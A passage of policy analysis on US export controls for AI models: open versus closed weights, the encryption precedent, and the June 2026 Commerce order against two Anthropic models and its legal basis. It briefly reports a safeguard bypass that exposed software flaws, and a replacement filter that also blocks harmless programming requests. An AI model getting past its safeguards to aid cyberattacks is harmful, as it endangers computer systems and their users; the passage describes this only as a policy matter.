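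These problems arise mostly under broad controls. Few small companies could afford to train a model large enough to fall under the AI Diffusion Rule, and the rule let American developers share controlled weights with their permanent foreign staff. The leading American laboratories also now routinely withhold the weights of their best models, so a licence requirement for closed weights would interfere with much less sharing than Flynn had in mind.

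### Would a control limit the spread?

The United States cannot control chips alone, even though they are physical objects made in a handful of factories. When it restricted chipmaking equipment in 2022, Dutch and Japanese companies kept delivering similar machines to China, in record quantities according to Cremean. Their governments later imposed controls too, but by then Huawei and SMIC had stocked up. Congress anticipated this problem in ECRA, which requires the State Department to propose new emerging-technology controls to the international groups that coordinate export rules. If a group has not adopted a control after three years, officials can reconsider whether national security justifies the United States keeping it alone. Supporters of the controls can reply that the allies did eventually join, and that the lesson is to bring them in earlier.

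Nobody can count copies of a model's weights the way they can count machines in a factory. Cremean adds that an adversary does not need the best model to do damage, and compares basic AI to fertiliser, which anyone can buy and some people make into bombs. A cheap drone with simple image recognition can find a target.

This is a weaker argument against controlling closed weights. Only a few developers have them, and those developers want to keep them secret, so the government would be regulating a small number of deliberate transfers.

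Open weights are much harder to control, because US export rules do not apply to most published software. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, software falls outside the rules once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example on a public website. A developer that publishes weights this way does not need a licence, whoever downloads them. On a strict reading, weights with limits on who may redistribute them might not qualify.

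The regulation has two exceptions. Published encryption software stays under control unless it meets certain conditions. Published files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm or its frame or receiver also stay under control. BIS could add a third exception for the weights of models with dangerous abilities. The firearms exception is a useful precedent because it covers files that people use to make something and seldom read for their ideas. But a third exception would work only if it stopped developers from publishing the weights.

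A rule that covers only closed models could also lead more people to use open ones. Suppose a software company in São Paulo needs a licence to use an American model. It can apply and wait, or it can download China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If it downloads Kimi, the American developer loses a customer to a Chinese rival, along with the chance to notice if that customer starts planning cyberattacks.

American companies use this argument to defend open models in general. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August says that American leadership will depend on a "strong, open ecosystem that diffuses into every sector" rather than on a single leading model. The letter had 77 signatories after OpenAI and Google joined, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*, but Anthropic and Amazon were not among them. Some signatories have an obvious interest, such as AMD, which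 sells chips that people use to run the models they download. Anthropic keeps its best models closed, yet it too opposed blanket bans on open models and asked regulators to concentrate on specific risks and misuse, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

Cremean concludes more generally that once a technology is widely available, it is too late to stop it from spreading, and the United States should try to dominate the market for it. Customers who depend on American products give Washington some influence, which it loses if they leave. This strategy works better for online services than for open weights, because a developer can cut off a subscriber but cannot take back weights that have been downloaded.

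One reply is that customers who need the best model do not switch so easily. A bank that tests its own defences might rather apply for a licence than move to an open model that is six or seven months behind in cybersecurity. A control on only the most dangerous abilities would therefore drive away far fewer customers than a control on every advanced model.

Another reply is that the government should examine open models too. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, criticises the Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews for apparently leaving out open models. If officials reviewed an American open model before its release, they could at least ask the developer to wait. A review of a Chinese model might warn American companies about it, but it could not limit the model's spread.

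Advocates of restraint accept some controls on AI software. BIS already restricts a narrow category of neural networks, those that automate the analysis of geographic images and three-dimensional measurements. Cremean approves of this because software that finds military equipment in satellite pictures is hard to build and is worth more to an army than to civilians. Flynn favoured controls on software for specific purposes such as surveillance and censorship, and thought AI researchers might welcome them.

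### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The Council on Foreign Relations' *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI* argues that the government should look at how its earlier technology controls turned out before it writes export controls for AI. The closest precedent is encryption, software that scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can read them. Banks and shops needed it as much as spies did, and anyone could copy it.

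For much of the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, at first under the same rules as weapons. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption products to the Commerce Department's list. His order, reprinted in the notes to the U.S. Code, allowed for controls that would encourage "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain the keys to encrypted messages. American companies often sold weaker encryption abroad than at home, but foreign programmers could write strong encryption from published mathematics, without American software or any special equipment. The controls therefore did badly on all three points that Congress later wrote into ECRA, and the government dropped most of the controls in 2000.

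By then they had also led to a dispute over free speech. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program he had written called Snuffle, but export rules stood in his way, as Lawfare recounts. He sued with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The government argued that it was regulating what the software did, not trying to suppress ideas. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges sided with Bernstein, reasoning that programmers use source code to communicate with one another. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they decided. In 2000 a different appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code.

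The EFF says its litigation helped establish that "code is speech", and that limits on access to AI models raise the same free-speech problem. *The Open Weight Paradox* goes further and says that courts have consistently treated computer code as protected speech. That overstates the case law, since the best-known opinion no longer stands. Lawfare argues that the protection should not extend to model weights at all, because people read source code to understand how a program works, while weights are only instructions for a machine.

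Lawfare seems right about ordinary use. A mathematician could read Snuffle and learn from it, while nobody can learn much by reading a trillion numbers. But researchers do use software to study weights and learn how models work, which they cannot do when the weights are unpublished. A court might protect the paper and code that describe a model and still let the government require a license for the weights.

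Developers might also argue that model weights are exempt from control under ECRA's section on emerging technologies. Congress barred Commerce from using that section to control anything covered by certain exceptions in the law on emergency economic powers, including one for "informational materials". An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog links that exception, and the one for published software, to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. But it is far from clear that a commercial model's weights are informational material in this sense.

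Closed models also differ from encryption in ways that strengthen the case for controls. A skilled programmer with an ordinary computer could write a good encryption program, but a leading model takes months of work on thousands of advanced chips, which the United States also restricts. Strong encryption mostly protects its user, whereas a model that finds software flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Open weights are much more like 1990s encryption, since anyone can copy them and the best ones are already foreign.

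The government kept some of its controls on encryption. Encryption remains on the Commerce Control List, and some developers who publish encryption software must notify the government. BIS could ask the same of developers who publish the weights of very capable models, which would give officials time to prepare without requiring anyone to get a licence.

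## Can export control law reach an AI model, and what did the June 2026 orders show?

Export control law probably allows the Commerce Department to require a licence before an American developer gives a model's weights to a foreigner. The law is much less likely to allow the department to stop foreigners from using a model over the internet. Commerce tried to do both in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It withdrew the order eighteen days later, before any court had ruled on it. This is the only time the United States has enforced export controls on commercial AI models.

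### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners who were using it to defend computer systems.

A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary, and the order stated that it created no licensing requirement, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic had let officials test Fable 5 in advance. A person close to the company said the officials had approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*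 (2026).

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). A foreign person, for this purpose, is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered a programmer in Toronto, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own engineers on work visas. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

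He also required "individually-validated" licences, which officials grant one application at a time. That process works for a shipment of machine tools but could not work for a product that, by Anthropic's count, had gone out to hundreds of millions of people.

HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it turned both models off for everybody, including Americans. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models, also lost access.

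Commerce eased the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the change let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The annex listed more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

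### Why did Commerce act?

Both sides say another company had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says this was Amazon, which is one of its main investors and supplies it with computing power. The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was and how Anthropic responded.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts the company's account with the government's, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) also said that the administration had first asked for a pause, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might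 take a few weeks. On this account, the order was partly meant to give the government time to prepare.

Anthropic replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had seen only a narrow bypass, which had revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known. In its later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI, could all find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If these results are right, Commerce was denying foreigners something they could get from a Chinese company. The tests are Anthropic's own, but Lutnick's letter contained no technical evidence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

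In its defence, Anthropic assumes that a government should control a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do. Joseph Hoefer, a Washington policy strategist, calls this the incremental-risk approach. His *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) describes the alternative of controlling any model that has a sensitive ability, whether or not others have it. That is easier to administer, and it lets officials act before an ability has spread too far to stop. But it would cover nearly every leading model, and officials reportedly had no plans to treat comparable models the same way. The order is therefore hard to explain under either approach, at least from the public evidence.

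The reported bypass also doesn't explain why Commerce controlled Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get past and was available only to chosen partners. Concern about those partners would explain it better. Semafor reported that officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations too closely linked to China, apparently meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. Hoefer mentions another, single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to the model. Anthropic says officials never raised that with it.

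Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on the government's own evaluation, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked who did the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests models. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested its safeguards before and after its June changes and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler and Anthropic could both be right, since strong safeguards can still have a weakness, and the center's findings would show how serious any weakness was.

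### What did Anthropic agree to?

Commerce withdrew the controls in return for three promises from Anthropic, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

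The company also trained a new filter that, by its own measurements, blocks the reported bypass more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often, mostly in ordinary programming work. Anthropic offered officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with the testing, and computing power for government research. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The scale would score a bypass on how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Commerce had published no such standard when it issued the order.

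Some of these promises resemble the voluntary scheme in the June executive order. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned that BIS could restrict the spread of a model if its developer ignored the scheme. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the scheme is if developers who stay out may face export controls. Taking part is not guaranteed to protect a developer either, since Anthropic had taken part in pre-release testing and still received the letter.

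### The power over emerging technologies

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which tells Commerce to control emerging technologies essential to national security (50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)). An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

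The section gives "informing a person that a license is required for export" as one way to impose an interim control, so Congress expected Commerce to send private letters. But the same sentence limits the power to "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, several departments identify the technologies together through a continuing process that includes a period for public comment. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been out for three days, and nothing public suggests that this process had identified them.

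Kessler told the House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. He said BIS can send an is-informed letter without the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. That may be true of letters in general, but it does not address this statute, which requires the departments to identify the technology before Commerce controls it.

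The government could reply that "interim" controls would be of little use if officials had to finish a long process first. It could also argue that Commerce had already asked the public about AI as an emerging technology in 2018, though asking for comments on a broad field is not the same as deciding that a technology belongs on the list. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

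ECRA also requires the Secretary to consider which countries already face restrictions, and who would use the technology, before deciding how strict a control should be. Lutnick's order put Canada under the same requirement as China. The statute only requires him to consider these factors, so this is a weaker objection than the missing identification.

### The military-intelligence rule

The other power, in section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), avoids that problem. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company that it needs a licence for any item the regulations cover if there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military-intelligence service will get it. The rule names China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, and covers others through the EAR's country groups. BIS does not need to put the item on the control list or consult the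 public first. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support for a finding of risk.

The order went far beyond the named countries, though. Commerce fairly often sends is-informed letters about chips and chipmaking equipment, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that those typically concern particular customers in China. Mayer Brown know of no earlier case in which BIS used such grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

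Commerce could defend this breadth by pointing to the word "diversion". A Chinese intelligence officer is unlikely to open an account under his own name, and resellers already pass requests from blocked Chinese users to American models. If Anthropic could not tell its customers apart, a rule limited to China might not have kept anyone out. But this defence would also justify requiring a licence worldwide for almost anything a spy might buy through a middleman. Lutnick also did not explain which intelligence uses he had in mind.

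Both powers apply only when a company exports, re-exports or transfers something that the regulations cover. If using Fable 5 over the internet does not count as any of these, neither power reaches ordinary customers, however great the risk.

### Is a model "technology"?

ECRA defines technology as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use another item, while the EAR use the word "required". A drawing of a missile engine is technology because engineers need it to build the engine. It is less obvious what item Fable 5 is necessary for, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not name one. The EAR's definition includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and plainly did not refer to AI systems like Fable 5.

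Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things that Commerce might be trying to control: the weights, dangerous answers and any use of the running model. He thinks the weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself, though customers never receive them.

The second, more inventive possibility is to treat a model's answer as controlled information. Suppose a user asks for help with attack software that is itself under export control, and the model writes out what the user needs to build it. That answer could be information necessary to develop a controlled item, and the developer has clearly released it to the user. This theory could support a rule against particular answers, but not a ban on using Fable 5 to translate a contract. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, adds that Commerce did not rely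 on this theory, since the order named the two models and no category of answer. The order also applied to answers that nobody had yet asked for.

Lawyers could dispute even whether the weights count as technology. The EAR treat software separately from technology, and they distinguish source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, which a machine runs. Showing a foreigner object code inside the United States is not a deemed export. Weights are more like object code, since a person who reads them learns very little. If a court classified them that way, the deemed export rule might not cover Anthropic's foreign engineers in California, although sending the file to another country would still be an export. This is not the usual view, and Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both treat weights as technology.

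The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic might use the exemption for published software. That seems unlikely to succeed, because the exemption covers software that people are free to pass on, and Anthropic offered the public a service while keeping the model file to itself.

### Is using a model a "release"?

Under export control law, an export means either sending an item abroad or a deemed export, which requires a release of technology or source code. When somebody in Toronto uses Fable 5 on an American server, the model's weights stay on that server. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

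| Who gets access | What they receive | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre abroad that runs its own copy | The weights | Yes |
| Anthropic engineer on a work visa who handles the weights | The weights | Probably |
| Programmer in Toronto | Answers | Doubtful, unless an answer contains controlled technology |
| French student in Boston | Answers | Doubtful, for the same reason |

BIS itself had taken the narrower view for years, in advisory opinions from 2009 and 2014 and, Mayer Brown notes, another from 2011. These opinions are not regulations, and an agency can change its position. But Commerce did so in Lutnick's private letter to one company, while all three opinions were still on the bureau's website for other companies to read.

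A 2016 regulation also supports the narrower view. According to the Harvard essay, BIS explained at the time that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily give someone the technology inside it, and that a "theoretical or potential" chance to get at technology is not a release. A release has to reveal something, and Fable 5's users see neither its weights nor its source code.

Commerce's best answer is probably distillation. If a Chinese laboratory can copy a model's abilities from its outputs, online access does reveal some of what the developer wants to keep secret. The Harvard essay replies that the EAR do not treat object code as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code with a lot of time and effort. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make online access a deemed export.

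The comparison is good, though distillation is now done on an industrial scale and may be easier than recovering source code. A court might accept that someone who copies a model through 20,000 false accounts has received technology. That argument would be much weaker for the student in Boston, who asks a few questions a day and could not train anything on the replies.

### Which steps decide the matter?

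The Harvard essay calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain", and Rozenshtein shared some of that doubt. He called the legal framework "at least facially plausible" but found it "far from clear" that using a model remotely is an export. He thought Commerce would have to defend a complete ban as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop dangerous answers. Rozenshtein published his article on 15 June, before he could read the letter. The Harvard essay could draw on the letter's text, which named neither the dangerous answers nor the controlled items they might help somebody build.

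For ordinary customers, the case depends on whether online use involves a release, and so counts as an export. The existing opinions and the 2016 regulation favour Anthropic's customers on this question. If online use is not an export, Commerce loses on both powers. If it is, the military-intelligence rule gives the department a usable basis for the order even if it ignored the process for emerging technologies, and the remaining question is whether the risk justified a worldwide order.

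Commerce has a much stronger case with Anthropic's foreign employees who work with the weights. But restricting them may also do the most damage, since some of them would be needed to repair the safeguards. Commerce exempted them on 26 June, four days before it released Fable 5 to the public again.

The answer may also depend on where a model runs. Anthropic offers Fable 5 directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a cloud company keeps a copy of the weights in a data centre abroad, someone has sent them out of the country, and Commerce can call that an export without a new legal theory.

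### Why has no court ruled?

Anthropic did not challenge the order, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to cancel the order.

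Legion argued that Commerce had gone beyond its powers under ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also claimed that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from this kind of control. That argument fits the model's answers, which people read, better than it fits the model's weights.

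Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, Legion's lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (31 July 2026). Commerce had withdrawn the order, so a judge had little left to cancel. *Legion LegalTech v. United States* therefore produced no ruling on whether a model is technology or whether online use is a release.

The same thing could easily happen again. A developer whose best product is offline loses customers every day, so it has good reason to negotiate even if it expects to win in court. Anthropic had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. It did sue over the Pentagon's separate decision to label it a supply-chain risk. A federal judge struck that decision down on 27 August, writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's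 Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The ruling rested on Anthropic's constitutional rights, so it does not settle the export question. It does show that judges will examine a claim of national security, but it came about six months after the designation, which is a long time for a model that may be out of date within a year.

Another order might be less disruptive for Americans. HSF Kramer report that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute to let it collect information about users' citizenship and nationality. If it can sort its customers by nationality next time, it could keep serving Americans and cut off everyone else. Fewer voters would notice, so Commerce would have less reason to hesitate before sending a letter.

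### What would put a control on firmer ground?

Commerce could publish a rule, and Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for items that do not yet have their own entry. BIS would have to specify which technical features make a model subject to control, so every developer could check its own models. This would end the secrecy and the focus on one company, but it would not make online use an export.

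Sanctions law is better suited to services. The Treasury already forbids some cloud services under its Russia sanctions, as the Harvard essay notes. But its power to do so comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which contains the protection for informational materials that Legion invoked. The Treasury also has no equivalent of the is-informed letter.

Congress could settle the question about remote use. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The bill would amend ECRA to let Commerce control a foreign person's access to a covered item through a network, including the internet. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) says Commerce would first have to determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

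The Senate sent the bill to its Banking Committee on 13 January, the last action listed in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). A Senate version, introduced by David McCormick of Pennsylvania in December 2025, went to the same committee. Unless both chambers pass one of these bills before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce a new one.

Critics of the June order use the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the power it claimed. Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items", according to his office. His statement is awkward for Commerce but not conclusive. Legislators sometimes pass a law to remove a doubt, and one chamber's vote in 2026 cannot change what Congress meant in 2018. Lawler and his allies were also concerned mainly with Chinese companies renting chips.

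The act alone would not be enough to control models, because it would extend existing controls to remote use, and BIS deleted the control-list entry for weights in November 2026. Commerce would still need a new entry, or an end-use rule such as the one on military intelligence, before it could require a licence for a particular model.

An earlier bill, the ENFORCE Act, dealt with the models themselves. Members of both parties introduced it in the House in May 2024. It would have given Commerce clear authority to control exports of AI systems that threaten national security and to bar Americans from helping foreigners develop them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill that month, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Commerce therefore relied in June 2026 on a statute that some of the lawmakers who oversee the department had thought needed strengthening for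 AI.

### Does the November rule avoid the problem?

Export control law mostly reaches rented chips, because BIS requires a licence to ship the chips and does not have to claim that a Chinese customer's later use of them is an export. A chip is a physical item on the control list, and sending one to Malaysia is clearly an export.

BIS also made the rule in a more ordinary way than Lutnick made his order. It published the text, with a numerical threshold, so companies can work out whether the rule covers them. Other AI developers could not do that after reading about Anthropic's letter. BIS gave existing data centres time to get licences. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* says that the rule took effect before the public could comment, but that comments are open for 60 days after publication, until mid-January 2027.

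BIS could use the same method for models that run abroad. It could license chips for a data centre in Malaysia on condition that the operator does not offer certain models to customers from China. Buyers would have accepted similar conditions under the AI Diffusion Rule. Because the restriction would be a condition of the chip purchase, nobody would have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is an export.

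The method works only where someone needs permission to ship or transfer a chip. Most of the AI computing power added in recent years is in the United States. If Anthropic answers a customer in Shanghai from a server in Virginia, no chip crosses a border, so the November rule does not apply. To require a licence for that, Commerce would have to return to the legal theory it used in June or get a new law from Congress.

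## What have officials said about wider AI controls, and what came next?

Officials have talked about controls on AI software since at least October 2022, but their public statements have been a poor guide to what Washington did next. The order that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 came ten days after President Trump signed a document disclaiming mandatory licences for new AI models. Press leaks about a particular draft have been a better guide than public statements.

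How reliably an official's statement predicts new export rules depends partly on the official's job. The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can often deliver a promised rule because BIS issues export rules, while a White House adviser can usually only predict that someone else will issue one.

| Date | Speaker, and power over export rules | Statement | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
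| Sept 2022 | Thea Kendler, assistant secretary at BIS | More restrictions may come | Chip controls within weeks |
| 12 Sept 2022 | Unnamed sources | New chip rules due next month | Chip controls 25 days later |
| 27 Oct 2022 | Alan Estevez, head of BIS | On controls in four areas, including AI software: "I would put down money on that" | Control on model weights after 26 months |
| May 2024 | Unnamed sources | Officials are considering curbs on closed models | Control on closed weights after 8 months |
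| 13 May 2025 | BIS | It will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and will rescind and replace it | No enforcement; rescission and a much narrower rule after 18 months |
| June 2025 | Tim Mooney, acting head of rule-writing at BIS | Rescission "hopefully" soon; replacement under discussion | The same, after 17 months |
| 6 May 2026 | Kevin Hassett, White House economic adviser; no direct power | Release models once "proven safe", like drugs | A voluntary scheme 27 days later |
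| 2 June 2026 | President Trump; directs the agencies | New testing scheme authorises no mandatory licensing | Licence order to Anthropic 10 days later |
| 13 June 2026 | Unnamed US officials | No plan to extend the order to other companies | No such order, but OpenAI limited a release at the government's request 13 days later |
| 8 July 2026 | Unnamed White House official | "No such permission is required or granted" | No formal permit; sources described approval in practice |
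| July 2026 | Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS | Expects more rules on releases of leading models | A November rule on rented chips, which dropped the control on weights |
| July 2026 | Scott Bessent, Treasury Secretary; runs sanctions | Sanctions and the Entity List "on the table" over copying | No listing for copying by mid-October |
| July 2026 | Abby Warren, nominee for Kendler's old post; no power yet | Will keep controls effective and up to date | Nothing specific to test |
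| Aug 2026 | Unnamed sources | A rule on remote access to chips is being drafted | The rule, about 3 months later |
| Oct 2026 | Emil Michael, Pentagon technology chief; can press for controls | Export controls are a fair tool against uncooperative developers | No further order to a developer by early December |
| 29 Nov 2026 | Hassett | Tighter chip controls if advanced chips are confirmed in China | Too recent to judge |

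### Hints and leaks, 2022 to 2024

As assistant secretary for export administration, Kendler helped run rule-making at BIS, so in September 2022 she was in a good position to know what was coming. BIS had been working on the October chip controls for some time. Estevez later said that they might be its most complex rule ever, and that BIS issued them when they were ready.

But officials who say that more restrictions may come are unlikely to be wrong. BIS issued major rules on AI chips in October 2022, October 2023, December 2024, January 2025, January 2026 and November 2026. The longest gap was about fourteen months, so a prediction of another chip rule at almost any point in those years would have come true within that time. The January 2026 rule, however, loosened the controls.

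The leak that September was much more informative. SiliconANGLE's *US to place new restrictions on chip technology exports to China* (2022) relays a Reuters report that Commerce planned to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, probably in October. Reuters' sources also said the rule would draw on letters Commerce had already sent to KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials, three American makers of chipmaking equipment. On 7 October, BIS announced the rule, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which did not cover AI models.

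Three weeks later, at the CNAS event, the moderator put several questions from the online audience to Estevez together, about quantum information science, biotechnology and AI software, and added one about algorithms. Estevez answered that he was watching all of these areas, that he met his staff every week to discuss what to control next, and that the law required him to identify emerging technologies. On whether new controls would follow, he said, "If I was a betting person I would put down money on that."

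He could fairly claim to have won the bet, since BIS put model weights on the control list in January 2025, while he was still in charge. But he had set no deadline, and a control on quantum computers alone would also have won it. He also can't have been thinking of anything much like the weights of today's models, because ChatGPT came out a month after he spoke. In January 2025 he described the October 2022 rule as dating from "before the explosion of ChatGPT", according to the transcript in CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department’s Role in Protecting Critical Technology*.

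At the end of the 2022 event, a reporter returned to the bet and asked whether allies would join any controls on quantum computing and AI. Estevez answered only about quantum, saying that if he were working on such a control, he would work with allies. He may have been hinting that quantum controls would come first, or quantum may just have been the first example that occurred to him.

Estevez was more exact about chips. Asked whether the performance threshold would rise as chips improved, he said, "We stand a floor, expect to be standing on that floor." A year later BIS changed the way it measured performance. Estevez told CSIS that after talking to people who had made semiconductors, "we realized we had the parameter wrong". The change tightened the controls, which was consistent with the spirit of his earlier answer. In January 2026 a different administration, which his answer could not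 bind, opened some chips above the threshold to case-by-case review.

Press reports in May 2024 came closer to the eventual control on models than Estevez had. They described possible curbs on closed models in particular, and the rule that followed eight months later covered closed weights but not open ones. The reports gave little detail about how the control would work, such as where the threshold would be or which countries it would favour.

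### The promised replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS said it would tell its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, would publish a notice rescinding it, and would issue a replacement "in the future", according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

From the start, BIS kept its promise not to enforce the rule. This was the easiest promise to keep because BIS only had to instruct its own staff, whereas rescinding the rule required other agencies to agree. Mooney, then acting director of the bureau's regulatory policy division, told an industry advisory committee that June that the rescission was in its second round of clearance between agencies. He hoped BIS would publish it "fairly soon", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still 'Discussing' Replacement for AI Diffusion,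 Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times*, but publication took another seventeen months.

The May announcement gave companies reason to expect a new rule, but Mooney's remarks showed that officials had not settled what, if anything, should go in it. He said the security concerns behind the old rule would not go away, but that "there's a lot of people discussing" what a new one should cover, and he wondered whether BIS needed specific provisions to "fill that void".

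Whether the November 2026 rule counts as the promised replacement depends partly on how "replacement" is defined. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called an early version a "cut-down AI diffusion rule". The November rule returns to the old concern about who uses American chips in other countries, but it does not replace the control on model weights, which BIS deleted at the same time. An American developer that held back its plans in 2025 because it expected new limits on sending weights abroad would have waited eighteen months to learn that there were none.

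BIS's other announcements on 13 May 2025 were a better guide to the November rule. BIS warned companies about letting American AI chips be used to train or run Chinese AI models, and gave examples of suspicious behaviour by customers. In November 2026 it began requiring licences for much of that business. When an agency calls a practice dangerous but has no rule that clearly forbids it, a rule may well follow, though this one took a year and a half.

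BIS also warned in May 2025 that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support Chinese military intelligence, even if they had broken no export rule. Mooney told industry to expect more additions to the list generally. BIS kept adding to the list for about four months, then made no additions between October 2025 and mid-July 2026. S&P Global reported that, by CSIS's calculation, this was the longest gap since 2008. Bessent gave his warning about the Entity List during that gap, and three months later the government still had not listed any Chinese company for copying American models.

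### Executive Order 14409

On 6 May 2026 Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, described a much stricter policy than the one Trump adopted. He told Fox Business that the administration was studying an order under which AI models that might create security weaknesses would be released after being "proven safe — just like an FDA drug", according to Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it, so his comparison, taken literally, implies a compulsory licence.

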